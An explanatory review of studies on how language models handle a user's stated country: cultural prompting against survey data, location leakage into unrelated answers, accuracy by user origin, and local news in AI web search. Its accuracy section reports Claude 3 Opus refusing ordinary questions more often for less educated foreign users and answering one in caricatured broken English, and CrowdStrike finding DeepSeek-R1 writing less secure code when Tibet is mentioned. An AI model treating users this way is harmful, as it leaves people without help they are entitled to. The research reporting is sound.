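One question is whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians and about 31% of Americans called it unacceptable. By default, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%, and "morally acceptable" got only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it. If the options are reduced to "unacceptable" and everything else, the similarity to Russia rises slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63, even though the model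 went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high.

Across all questions, the model's default answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as people in one of six countries would, the model generally gave answers most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have this effect.

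### Cultural prompting in 107 countries

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues proposed such prompts as a remedy any user could apply, and called the method "cultural prompting". The base prompt begins "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The regional prompt adds that this person was born in, and lives in, a particular country.

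The study used ten survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride. A statistical method called principal component analysis turns the answers into a position on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as tolerance and gender equality), and the other from traditional to secular values. Alignment is the straight-line distance between the model's position and the country's average position:

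distance = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model can be close to a country on the map and still answer individual questions differently from people there.

The team tested five OpenAI models on 107 countries and territories and averaged the results over ten wordings (one for GPT-3).

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that improved | Countries that did not |
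|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% | 29.0% |

GPT-4o, the newest of the five, had the smallest average distance but also the largest share of countries that did not improve, 31 of the 107. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The distance rose most for Finland (0.20 to 2.43), Andorra (0.21 to 2.26), Switzerland (0.45 to 2.48), Luxembourg (0.59 to 2.72) and Taiwan (2.40 to 3.94).

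### Why naming a country can make the answer worse

Four of those five places were already very close to GPT-4o's default answers, so they had almost no room to improve. If naming a country always left an error of 1.57, the model's average, every country that started closer than that would get worse. This explains why Finland's result got worse, but not why Finland ended up much further away than the average country. It also doesn't explain the result for Taiwan, which started at about the average distance.

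Overshooting better explains the size of the losses. In the Russian example, the model justified its answer with "traditional Russian family values" and Orthodox Christianity, and exaggerated a conservatism that the survey barely shows. Some answers to users who stated their location exaggerated in a similar way.

The format of the test may cause some of the overshooting. Tao and colleagues asked for a single answer from an average person. If 60% of a country's people say that most people can be trusted, "can be trusted" is the best single answer, but it places the country on the map as if everyone had said so.

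A newer experiment supports this explanation. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models what share of a country's adults would choose each option. When the prompt named only the country, none of the models spread the 40 countries significantly further apart than the surveys did, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-Plus placed them too close together on at least one axis. These models are also much newer than GPT-4o, so the change of format may not fully explain the result.

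Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen too little text about some countries and learned only superficial associations. *Implicit bias in digital health* provides some evidence for this, as it found that models represent health attitudes more faithfully for countries where more people use the internet. But missing information probably doesn't explain the losses in Finland and Switzerland. The largest errors in the experiment by Daryani and colleagues were for Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, most of which have plenty of text online. Jordan's gain also shows that a model can score well with a rough idea of a country if that country differs from the default in an obvious way.

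### Whether newer models do better

The average benefit has grown. Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance by 35%. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five open-weight models with the prompt "You are a citizen of" followed by the country, and found cuts of 29% to 56%. In the experiment by Daryani and colleagues, the cuts were 61% to 71%:

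| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 |

These distances use a different scale from Tao and colleagues', so only the percentages can be compared, and even those come from different sets of countries.

Neither of these newer studies reports the share of countries whose answers got worse, so it is unknown whether that share has shrunk. The second study's 40 countries also exclude Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, where GPT-4o did so badly. The results for the United States are an encouraging sign for countries close to the default. Naming it moved the answers of Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Qwen by only 0.08 to 0.11 units, so it cannot have increased their error by more than that. That limit is less than a fifth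 of each model's average distance with no country named, whereas naming Finland increased GPT-4o's error by 92% of the equivalent average. Daryani and colleagues have published their map positions, so anyone could count the countries whose answers got worse.

Smaller studies show that the problem persisted in 2025. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a 24-question survey based on social psychologist Geert Hofstede's work and added up how far their answers differed from each country's survey results on six scales. Naming the country brought seven of the eight models closer to those results overall. The exception, Llama 3.1 405B, got worse for five of the six countries.

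| Country named | Change in total distance, all eight models |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

When told to answer as French people would, every model gave answers closer to the American survey results than to the French ones. The models may have fallen back on a general idea of a Western country, which resembles the United States more than France. They don't seem to have exaggerated French views. Luther and Brown do think GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 changed their answers too much when given a country, since their answers varied most between countries without being especially close to the survey results.

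### Wording, order and language

A prompt can give the user's country ("I am from Egypt") or ask the model to predict how people there would answer ("How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"). In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared prompts like these on 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 countries, in the local survey language. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the survey results than the plain question in English did, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the answers moved further from the survey results.

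| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from…" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from…" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from… would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best in every model except Claude, where the three country prompts worked about equally well. Even GPT-5.4's gap only fell from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of that gap cannot close, because the model picked one option while people's answers were spread over several.

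The weak result for "I am from…" is not necessarily a failure, because the prompt states a location, and someone who mentions their country may not want the model to adopt the majority opinion there.

The gains were largest for religion and smallest for questions about institutions and democracy. They were also small for Britain, Canada and the United States, whose survey results are closer to the models' default answers. Qwen's answers moved 0.012 to 0.030 further from the survey results for all three countries, even when it was asked for a prediction. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, obvious differences between countries better than subtle ones, which fits the contrast between Jordan and Finland.

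A better prompt can help, but writing one that works for every model is difficult. Eren and colleagues used software to rewrite the country prompt repeatedly, keeping the versions that reduced the distance. They then tested the tuned prompts on countries not used for tuning. The best one cut Llama 4's average distance from 2.01 to 0.82. For Llama 3.3, the simple "You are a citizen of" worked better than any tuned prompt.

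Wording unrelated to countries can also change a model's answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reports that changing only the tone of the instruction, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on a map built like that of Tao and colleagues. By comparison, naming the country improved GPT-4o's average distance by only 0.85. Mistral-7B moved the most in the tone experiment, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. The experiment covered only default answers, so it doesn't show that answers to country prompts are equally sensitive to tone. But it does mean that results from a single wording are weak evidence that a model is closer to one country than to another.

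Asking a model to estimate what share of people would choose each option seems to give more stable results. Daryani and colleagues cite research in which estimates from the original prompts correlated above 0.96 with those from altered versions.

Much less is known about the effect of the order of the options. Tao and colleagues kept it fixed, so their results cannot show whether it matters. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) varied the order of the questions and found fairly consistent values when the prompts stayed in one language. Changing the language had a larger effect.

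That effect doesn't reliably bring answers closer to those of people in the country where the language is spoken, as the first row of the table shows. Naming the country usually does more, as it did for scholar lists, but its effect can overlap with that of prompting in the local language. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), naming China improved alignment with Chinese survey results by 29.8% when the prompt was in English, but by only a further 7.5% when it was already in Chinese.

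### What a national average leaves out

All these scores treat each country as a single target, although its people disagree. More Russians consider sex before marriage acceptable than unacceptable, but the country prompt left that view almost absent from the model's answers. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a country hides such differences. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore compares models with individuals of different social backgrounds, using a survey of 29 European countries and Israel.

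The default answer, given when the prompt names no country, also understates disagreement. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The default answer therefore misrepresented even American opinion, which is among the national opinions it usually resembles most.

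The map is based on average answers, so it cannot show whether a model has misjudged how much people in a country disagree. On a scale from 1 to 10, a country where everyone answers 5 or 6 can have the same average as one where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10. Daryani and colleagues asked models for the full range of answers but reduced it to an average for the map, so the small errors they found don't show that the models estimated the amount of disagreement correctly.

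National averages also go out of date. With no year in the prompt, the four models' answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one for each country. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made practically no difference.

A user who wants to know what people in a country think can ask the model how opinion there is divided, instead of asking it to answer as one of them. This at least lets the answer include minority views, and the user can compare the model's estimate of how many people hold each view with a published survey.

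## Side effects of a stated location on unrelated answers

Someone who wants local advice may save their country in a chatbot's settings. The location then accompanies every later request, including those unrelated to place. Chatbots can also save a location without being asked. According to *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), the memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude automatically extract facts about users and apply them to all future conversations. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes the default method as listing the saved facts in the model's context.

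A saved location might make the model bring up the user's country where it isn't relevant or answer ordinary questions less accurately.

### How often the country turns up

*Location leakage* is the mention of a user's location in an answer to a request unrelated to location. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, measured it with 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor or the plot of an action film. They paired each request with each of 193 countries, giving 19,300 answers per model and method.

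The models received the country in a short block headed "user profile" before the request, in a system prompt that described the model as an assistant for a user in that country, or in both. Without a location, the models named the country in at most 0.04% of answers.

| Model | Profile block | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
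| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

When asked for a metaphor involving time, with Kiribati in the profile, Qwen3-8B began: "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

The best place for the location depends on the model. Moving it from the block to the system prompt cut Claude's leakage by three quarters but increased GPT-5-nano's. Giving it twice increased leakage in three models, yet Claude leaked less with both than with the block alone. (GPT-5-nano's figure for both methods comes from only 5,363 answers.)

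The wording of the system prompt may have encouraged some of the leakage. One version in the paper also tells the model to "avoid being generic", and adding local detail is an easy way to do that. The appendix gives shorter versions without that phrase, so it is unclear how much the phrase contributed.

In Col and Chan's second test, which used 52 story prompts, Qwen3-8B's leakage rate rose from a baseline of 0.5% to 21.3% with both methods. The paper's abstract reports story figures for Qwen and Claude alongside Llama's 31.7% for the open-ended requests. This makes Claude look less prone to leakage than it was, because its highest rate on the open-ended requests was 16.0%, about twice its rate on stories.

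The abstract also includes the claim that leakage rose "up to 793 times above baseline". That baseline was eight leaks in 19,300 answers, and eight more would have halved the multiple, so the rates themselves are more informative.

The paper's 22.29% leakage rate for Llama with the profile block is in doubt, because the 1,714 reported leaks are 8.9% of 19,300 answers. The count may come from a smaller sample of about 7,700 answers, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. If 8.9% is right, the block caused less than half as much leakage in Llama as the system prompt did, instead of about the same amount.

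### How the software counted leaks

The software searched for the country's name, or any word of more than three letters from that name. This method misses many leaks. Of the three sample leaks printed in the paper, one mentions Bishkek for a user in Kyrgyzstan and another mentions Sydney for a user in Australia, but neither quotation contains the country's name. The search also wouldn't match "French" to "France". Col and Chan therefore describe their rates as a lower bound.

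The rule can also produce false matches. The word "islands" is enough for a match if the user is in the Solomon Islands or the Marshall Islands, and a fairy tale about a kingdom could match the United Kingdom. These false matches must be rare in answers written without a location, or the baseline would be higher. But a model given the Solomon Islands as the location may well write about islands more often without naming the country.

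Oceania had the highest leakage in all five models when Col and Chan averaged the three methods. Its rate was 1.03 to 1.62 times each model's global average, compared with 0.75 to 1.01 times for Asia. For Claude with the profile block, this works out to leakage in about 23% of answers for users in Oceania and 12% for users in Asia. The matching rule may explain a little of Oceania's lead, but only two of its 14 countries have "Islands" in their names. On the story prompts, leakage was concentrated in North America and Western Europe, so the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of request.

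Col and Chan also compared leakage with national statistics. Income per person and internet use made no significant difference. Countries where more people enrol in higher education had slightly less leakage, but the correlation of −0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between countries.

### The "Unknown" profile

Col and Chan tested whether the profile itself causes leakage by keeping it but replacing the country with "Unknown". For Llama, they report leakage of 0.48% with the block, 2.23% with the system prompt and 2.86% with both, or 12 to 72 times the baseline. They conclude that a profile makes a model more likely to leak even when it names no country.

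The scoring method described in the appendix undermines this comparison. In the "Unknown" condition, the software counted any answer containing the word "Unknown" as a leak, whereas the baseline counts country names. "Unknown" is an ordinary word that appears in stories and metaphors even when the prompt has no profile. A fair baseline would be the share of answers to no-profile prompts that contain the word, which the paper doesn't report.

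Some of these leaks are real errors. One answer recommended "the best vacation spots for Unknown locals", which shows that the model mistook the placeholder "Unknown" for a place. But repeating a word from the prompt is different from naming a country the prompt didn't mention. Counting the real countries named in these answers would have tested the claim directly.

### When local detail is welcome

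Col and Chan acknowledge that many users want localized answers, and that it's hard to say when leakage counts as an error. Their definition treats any mention of the user's country as a failure unless the request calls for one. That seems right for a request for a metaphor about time, but an action film has to be set somewhere, and an Australian may be happy to see it set in Sydney.

Answers can still favour one place when the leakage rate is zero. If a model sets a film in Los Angeles for a user in Kenya, the software records no leak, because it checks only for Kenya. Because models often default to the United States, some leakage may just replace an American setting with a local one.

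*PersistBench* (2026), a test of chatbot memory, includes requests that saved facts should influence, so a model that ignores its memory altogether can't get a good score. Similar requests that a stated location should influence would show whether a model with little location leakage uses the location sensibly or just overlooks it.

Until then, the main concern for users is control over the stated location. At Claude's rate with the profile block, about one in six answers to open-ended requests would name the user's country. Users who typed their location into the request can delete it and try again, but those who saved it months ago may have forgotten doing so. If the platform added the location, users may never find out why a birthday poem mentions their country.

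Retraining did not help in the one attempt Col and Chan report. They trained Llama and Qwen further on examples that paired every country with the same neutral answer. Llama's leakage went from 13.74% to 13.56% and Qwen's from 12.80% to 12.88%, both within the margin of error. Col and Chan infer that the leakage is deeply embedded in the weights. But they tried only one lightweight method, and changes this small could also mean that the training barely affected the models' behaviour.

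### Accuracy and the user's country in 2024

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B give worse answers to some people than to others. They placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

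To compare countries, the researchers used biographies of a man and a woman from each of the United States, Iran and China. They adapted the highly educated versions from real PhD students' web pages and generated the less educated ones. The table gives Claude 3 Opus's share of correct answers, averaged over the man and the woman.

| User | TruthfulQA, highly educated | TruthfulQA, less educated | SciQ, highly educated | SciQ, less educated |
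|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 78.2% | 78.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| United States | 79.7% | 74.6% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Iran | 74.1% | 73.6% | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| China | 81.6% | 73.2% | 95.5% | 83.8% |

Among highly educated users, only the Iranians got worse answers than people who gave no biography, while the Chinese users got better answers on TruthfulQA. On science questions, accuracy was about 3 points lower for less educated Americans than for highly educated ones. The same gap was about 12 points for both Chinese and Iranian users.

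The other two models, GPT-4 and Llama, showed almost no difference between countries. On the science questions, GPT-4 got 93% to 94% right for less educated users from all three countries, and Llama got 74% to 77% right. Llama had scored 88.7% without a biography, so its accuracy fell by about 12 to 15 points for these users, but it fell about as much for Americans as for the others. The paper's claim that models underperform for people from outside the United States therefore relies mainly on the results for Claude 3 Opus.

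Even in Claude, the country alone may not have caused the difference, because the biographies also differed in university, hobbies and style of English. In a second experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues kept the wording and hobbies as similar as possible within each pair of educated and less educated users. Claude then answered 94.8% of science questions correctly for the educated Iranian and 94.1% for the educated American. For the less educated users, the figures were 69.3% for the Iranian and 91.7% for the American.

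Refusals explain part of the loss, since they counted as failures to answer correctly. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% without a biography. It refused to answer some Russian and Iranian users' questions about nuclear power or ovulation, although it answered the same questions for others.

Other replies suggest that Claude mistook the user's biography for a character to play. When a less educated foreign user asked about investing to beat inflation, it answered in broken English, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The prompt didn't explain whom the biography described, which may have made the mistake easy. "I live in Iran" on its own would be much less likely to cause it.

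### Whether newer models still do this

The study tested models from 2024, although MIT News covered it in February 2026. No published test seems to have repeated its comparison between countries on the leading models of 2026, so the evidence on newer models comes from experiments that differ from the study in important ways.

The closest work is *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), which set out to extend the 2024 study using Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. In its prompts, a user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man and asked the model to complete a sentence from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion or politics. When the user said he was Black, the models refused more often and their answers were less like the original text. This shows that some newer models still treat users differently because of a stated identity, but the topics were sensitive, and models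 are already cautious about those.

*Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use* found that accuracy hardly varied by location. On a four-point scale, ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.97 for the United States, 3.94 for England and 3.93 for Türkiye, while Copilot's averaged 3.75, 3.76 and 3.68. Scores differed more between the two chatbots than between locations.

Several experiments put the country in the task instead of in a description of the user. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) rewrote school mathematics problems to fit different countries. The largest reported drop in accuracy was 4.0%, for Llama 3.1-8B on the Haitian version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most stable model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on logic problems about people with names from seven nationalities. For 23 of them, scores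 with each nationality's names were within 4.7 points of scores with the letters X and Y. A small DeepSeek model did 13 to 34 points worse with names, mostly because it refused to answer. As with Claude 3 Opus, the large gap came with uneven refusals, which ranged from 46% for Indian names to 87% for Japanese names.

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) added a single country cue to an otherwise fixed prompt asking models to estimate the difficulty of Brazilian exam questions. The estimates shifted slightly but systematically, and the shifts varied by model and school subject.

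A stated location can also affect the security of code that a model writes. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the client. The code had serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt included no description, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have taught it to associate words like "Tibet" with something negative.

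Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that this is one very specific scenario and may be an especially bad one. The 27.2% has a margin of error of at least five points because each description had only 250 answers, and the most striking of 121 results will usually overstate the typical effect. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet in general, but gives no rates for the other places it tested (the United States, Hong Kong and Taiwan).

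Leaving out the country doesn't remove every difference between answers, because the way a person writes also affects them. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found that 34 open-weight models gave substantially worse responses to the least fluent English prompts than to the most fluent. Some of the 2024 biographies imitated broken English, so that wording may have caused part of the loss in quality attributed to users being foreign.

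Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed real people's earlier conversations before questions about health, law, benefits, politics and pay. In some of these areas, Llama 3's and Qwen3's answers varied with the person's region of birth or residence on at least half of the questions. However, with about 8,000 conversations per question, the test can detect very small shifts in the probability of a "yes". The study measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct.

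### Asking the model to ignore the user's background

A user might keep a saved location but add an instruction to ignore it when it's irrelevant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested a similar instruction with 18 identities, such as "teenager", "Hindu" and "unemployed". None was a country, but the prompt introduced the identity with "I am", which is also how many location statements begin.

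In Llama 3.3-70B, the stated identity changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 3.8%. The model's knowledge seemed unaffected, since a simple classifier reading its activations could tell true answers from false ones with 86% to 87% accuracy whatever the identity. The identity appears to influence which answer the model gives, much as a location can bring out latent knowledge, but here the change is unwanted.

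Across three models and four tests, the instruction reduced the differences between identities in seven cases and increased them in five. Removing irrelevant identities from the prompt before the model saw it reduced the differences in all twelve cases, by 77% on average. The equivalent for a location is to leave the country out of the saved settings and type it only into requests where it matters.

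## Setting a location in AI web search: news from Latin America

A person in Lima who asks a chatbot about a strike in Peru will probably want some Peruvian reporting among the sources. Many chatbots now search the web to answer questions like this, and the company running the chatbot can attach the user's country to the search.

In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared the news sources that language models and ordinary search engines return for nine countries. Each of the four models gave people searching from their own country, in its main language, a smaller share of domestic news than the average search engine did.

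### How a location can drop out of a search

A model with web search usually writes its own search queries instead of passing on the user's words. A search provider returns a ranked list of pages, and the model selects some to read and cite. The location can be lost at any of these steps.

The user's location may be missing or wrong from the start. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT estimates it from the user's IP address, which identifies their internet connection. A VPN, which routes traffic through another place, can make this estimate wrong. Other companies' apps that use OpenAI's models have to supply the location themselves. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a developer reports that turning on web search without giving a location added a line to GPT-5.5's instructions placing the user in the United States. Someone replying on OpenAI's forum called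 this expected behaviour.

The next risk is that the search query may not reflect where the user is. In OpenAI's example, a user in San Francisco asks for good restaurants "near me", and ChatGPT searches for "top restaurants San Francisco". A question about a named politician doesn't need a place in the same obvious way, so the model may leave the location out of the query. The model can also search in a different language from the user's. In the same forum thread, another developer asked GPT-5.5 in Japanese about the latest news, and it searched for "latest news" in English. The results included British, Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Nigerian sites, but no major Japanese outlet.

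ChatGPT may pass the general location to the search provider, but a large foreign site can still outrank a small domestic one. Some outlets also restrict AI companies' access. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, questioned six chatbots about stories the BBC had just published. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. They think much of this difference comes from the BBC's restrictions and how far each company respects them.

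Finally, the model chooses which pages to cite. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites. A Peruvian newspaper could therefore inform an answer without being cited in it.

### Four kinds of user

Kerche and colleagues took their events from GDELT, a database of worldwide news coverage. They selected 1,901 events from April 29 to May 29, 2025, in Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti. GPT-4o mini turned each headline into a question and translated the question into Portuguese for Brazil, French for Haiti and Spanish for the rest.

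The team sent the questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four models, making 49,207 requests in all. They varied the language and the location separately, which gives four types of user:

| User type | Location | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Country of the event | Local |
| Diaspora | United States | Local |
| Tourist | Country of the event | English |
| Foreigner | United States | English |

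The location was a country code in a setting that only developers see. The questions included neither the user's location nor a request for domestic outlets. The experiment therefore tests a setting that a platform controls, not a regional prompt that a user types, and relying on foreign newspapers did not violate any instruction.

The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in November 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and Grok 3 and the search version of GPT-4o mini date from early 2025. OpenAI shut down that version of GPT-4o mini in July 2026. The paper gives no date for its version of the fourth model, Perplexity's Sonar.

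The first measure is the share of domestic outlets:

domestic share = average over all answers of (domestic news outlets in the answer / all news outlets in the answer)

An outlet counts as domestic if it comes from the country of the event. Each answer has equal weight, so one domestic outlet out of two counts as much as five out of ten.

The second measure is the effective number of outlets, which shows how much a system relies on the same few sources. Pick two answers at random, then one outlet from each:

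effective number of outlets = 1 / probability that the two outlets are the same

Suppose each answer cites one outlet. If the answers are spread evenly over 50 outlets, the probability of a match is 1 in 50 and the effective number is 50. If half the answers cite one outlet and the rest are spread evenly over the other 49, the effective number falls to about 4, even though all 50 still appear.

### Less domestic news for local users

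On average, 41.3% of the outlets that search engines returned to local users were domestic. The share was 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT-4o mini, 9.2 points lower for Claude, 9.5 for Grok and 11.6 for Perplexity.

GPT-4o mini's better result may be partly due to how the team collected the sources. For this model, they could see only the sources cited in the answer, while for the others they counted every page retrieved, cited or not. The results therefore don't show how much domestic news Claude, Grok or Perplexity cited in their answers.

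Only Brazil and Argentina had an average domestic share above 50% across all the systems. The share generally rose with the number of websites registered under a country's own web suffix, such as .br for Brazil, so part of the problem is how much each country publishes online. The share also varied by search engine. In Peru, Google's share differed from those of the other engines by more than 20 points, which was larger than the average gap between any model and the search engines. Google returned the least domestic news of the three engines for every type of user, but three of the four models returned significantly less than Google to local users.

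The domestic share should not be 100%, because 771 of the 1,901 events involved more than one country, and some had little to do with the country they were filed under. One sample question for Mexico is about weekend events in the Quad Cities, in Iowa and Illinois, and one for Brazil is about when an American-Israeli hostage will be released. Foreign outlets are the natural sources for both, so the 41.3% is hard to judge by itself. The gap between models and search engines is better evidence of a problem, because every system received the same questions.

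### Variety depends more on language

The effective number of outlets differed most between languages, at least for search engines. These are the figures for questions about the same country:

| System | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 | 31 | 40 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Grok 3 | 42 | 40 | 48 | 45 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18 | 17 | 39 | 35 |
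| Google | 24 | 31 | 65 | 80 |
| Bing | 54 | 49 | 78 | 87 |
| Yahoo | 45 | 40 | 79 | 83 |

In English, every model drew on a narrower set of outlets than any search engine. For local users, Grok and Claude had more variety than Google but less than Bing and Yahoo.

More variety isn't always better for someone who wants local reporting. A search in English can draw on news sites all over the world, while a search limited to Salvadoran newspapers has few to choose from. A location setting that worked well could therefore reduce variety, as the scholar prompts did for Japan. But GPT-4o mini and Perplexity did worse than the average search engine on both measures for local users, so a stronger focus on domestic news can't explain their lack of variety.

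### What the location setting changed

Local and diaspora users ask the same question in the same language, so comparing them isolates the effect of location. The paper reports each model's domestic share relative to the average search engine for the same type of user. Subtracting the diaspora figure from the local one shows whether setting a location raised the model's domestic share more or less than it raised the search engines' share.

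| Model | Local users, compared with search engines | Diaspora users, compared with search engines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +1.5 | −5.1 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −11.6 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −10.1 |

All figures are in percentage points. The −5.1 for Claude means that when the user moved from the United States to the country of the event, the change in domestic share was 5.1 points lower for Claude than for the average search engine. Except for Claude, the models did about as well as the search engines for diaspora users, so most of the shortfall for local users comes from the models making less use of the location.

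Perplexity can serve as a baseline for estimating the absolute effect of location, because Kerche and colleagues conclude that it doesn't appear to adapt its answers to the user's location. If its domestic share was the same for local and diaspora users, then location added about 10 points to the domestic share of the search engines, about 5 points each to Claude and GPT-4o mini, and nothing to Grok.

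By this estimate, the location didn't affect Grok's answers either, which the paper doesn't mention. The variety of Grok's outlets supports this. Across all nine countries, its effective number of outlets was nearly the same for local users (147.5) and diaspora users (148.8), while Claude's was 127.6 for local users and 91.2 for diaspora users.

The same calculation for English, with tourists and foreigners, gives gains of about 5.5 points for the search engines, 7 for Claude, 8 for GPT-4o mini and almost none for Grok. So Claude and GPT-4o mini, the two models that seem to have used the location, gained at least as much from it in English as the search engines did. These estimates are rough, partly because Claude's search was available in only five of the nine countries and Bing's results were missing for Brazil.

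The experiment can't show at what stage Grok and Perplexity lost the location. Their search providers may have ignored the country code or given it too little weight in the ranking to matter. A user could get around either problem by naming the country in the question, as long as the model kept it in the search query.

### Asking for local news in words

The obvious next experiment is to ask the same question with and without a phrase such as "use Peruvian newspapers". Nobody seems to have published this experiment, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close.

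In *Using LLMs for News*, BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues used a VPN to make their requests appear to come from 18 countries. Over six days in February 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for "todays news" and collected 972 answers. The United States featured prominently in the answers for every country. Some answers came back in the local language although the request was in English, so the location did sometimes reach the model.

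Their measure of local focus is less convincing. They averaged the distance from the user to every place mentioned in an answer and converted it to a scale from 0 (local) to 1 (global). France scored 0.25 and Argentina 0.63, but Argentina is far from most of the places that make world news. The same answer mentioning Washington, London and Kyiv would average about 2,800 km for a user in Paris and 10,800 km for one in Buenos Aires. The study therefore can't show that the chatbots served Argentina worse than France.

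*AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (University of Sydney, 2026) describes how a researcher at the university used Microsoft's Copilot with an Australian location. Only about a fifth of 434 news summaries linked to Australian media, and three of the seven prompts produced no Australian sources. However, the prompts were globally focused, including one for "the top global news stories today". As in the Latin American experiment, the system had the location but no instruction to use local outlets.

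Naming an outlet in the question has a clearer effect. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on Canadian news. The Local News Initiative's *Researchers document AI firms' pilfering of news sites* (2026) reports that, with web search on, 52% of answers linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named the source in the text. When the question asked about a story from a specific outlet, the answers named the source 74% to 97% of the time. Part of that rise is trivial, because a model can repeat the outlet's name from the question without reading its article.

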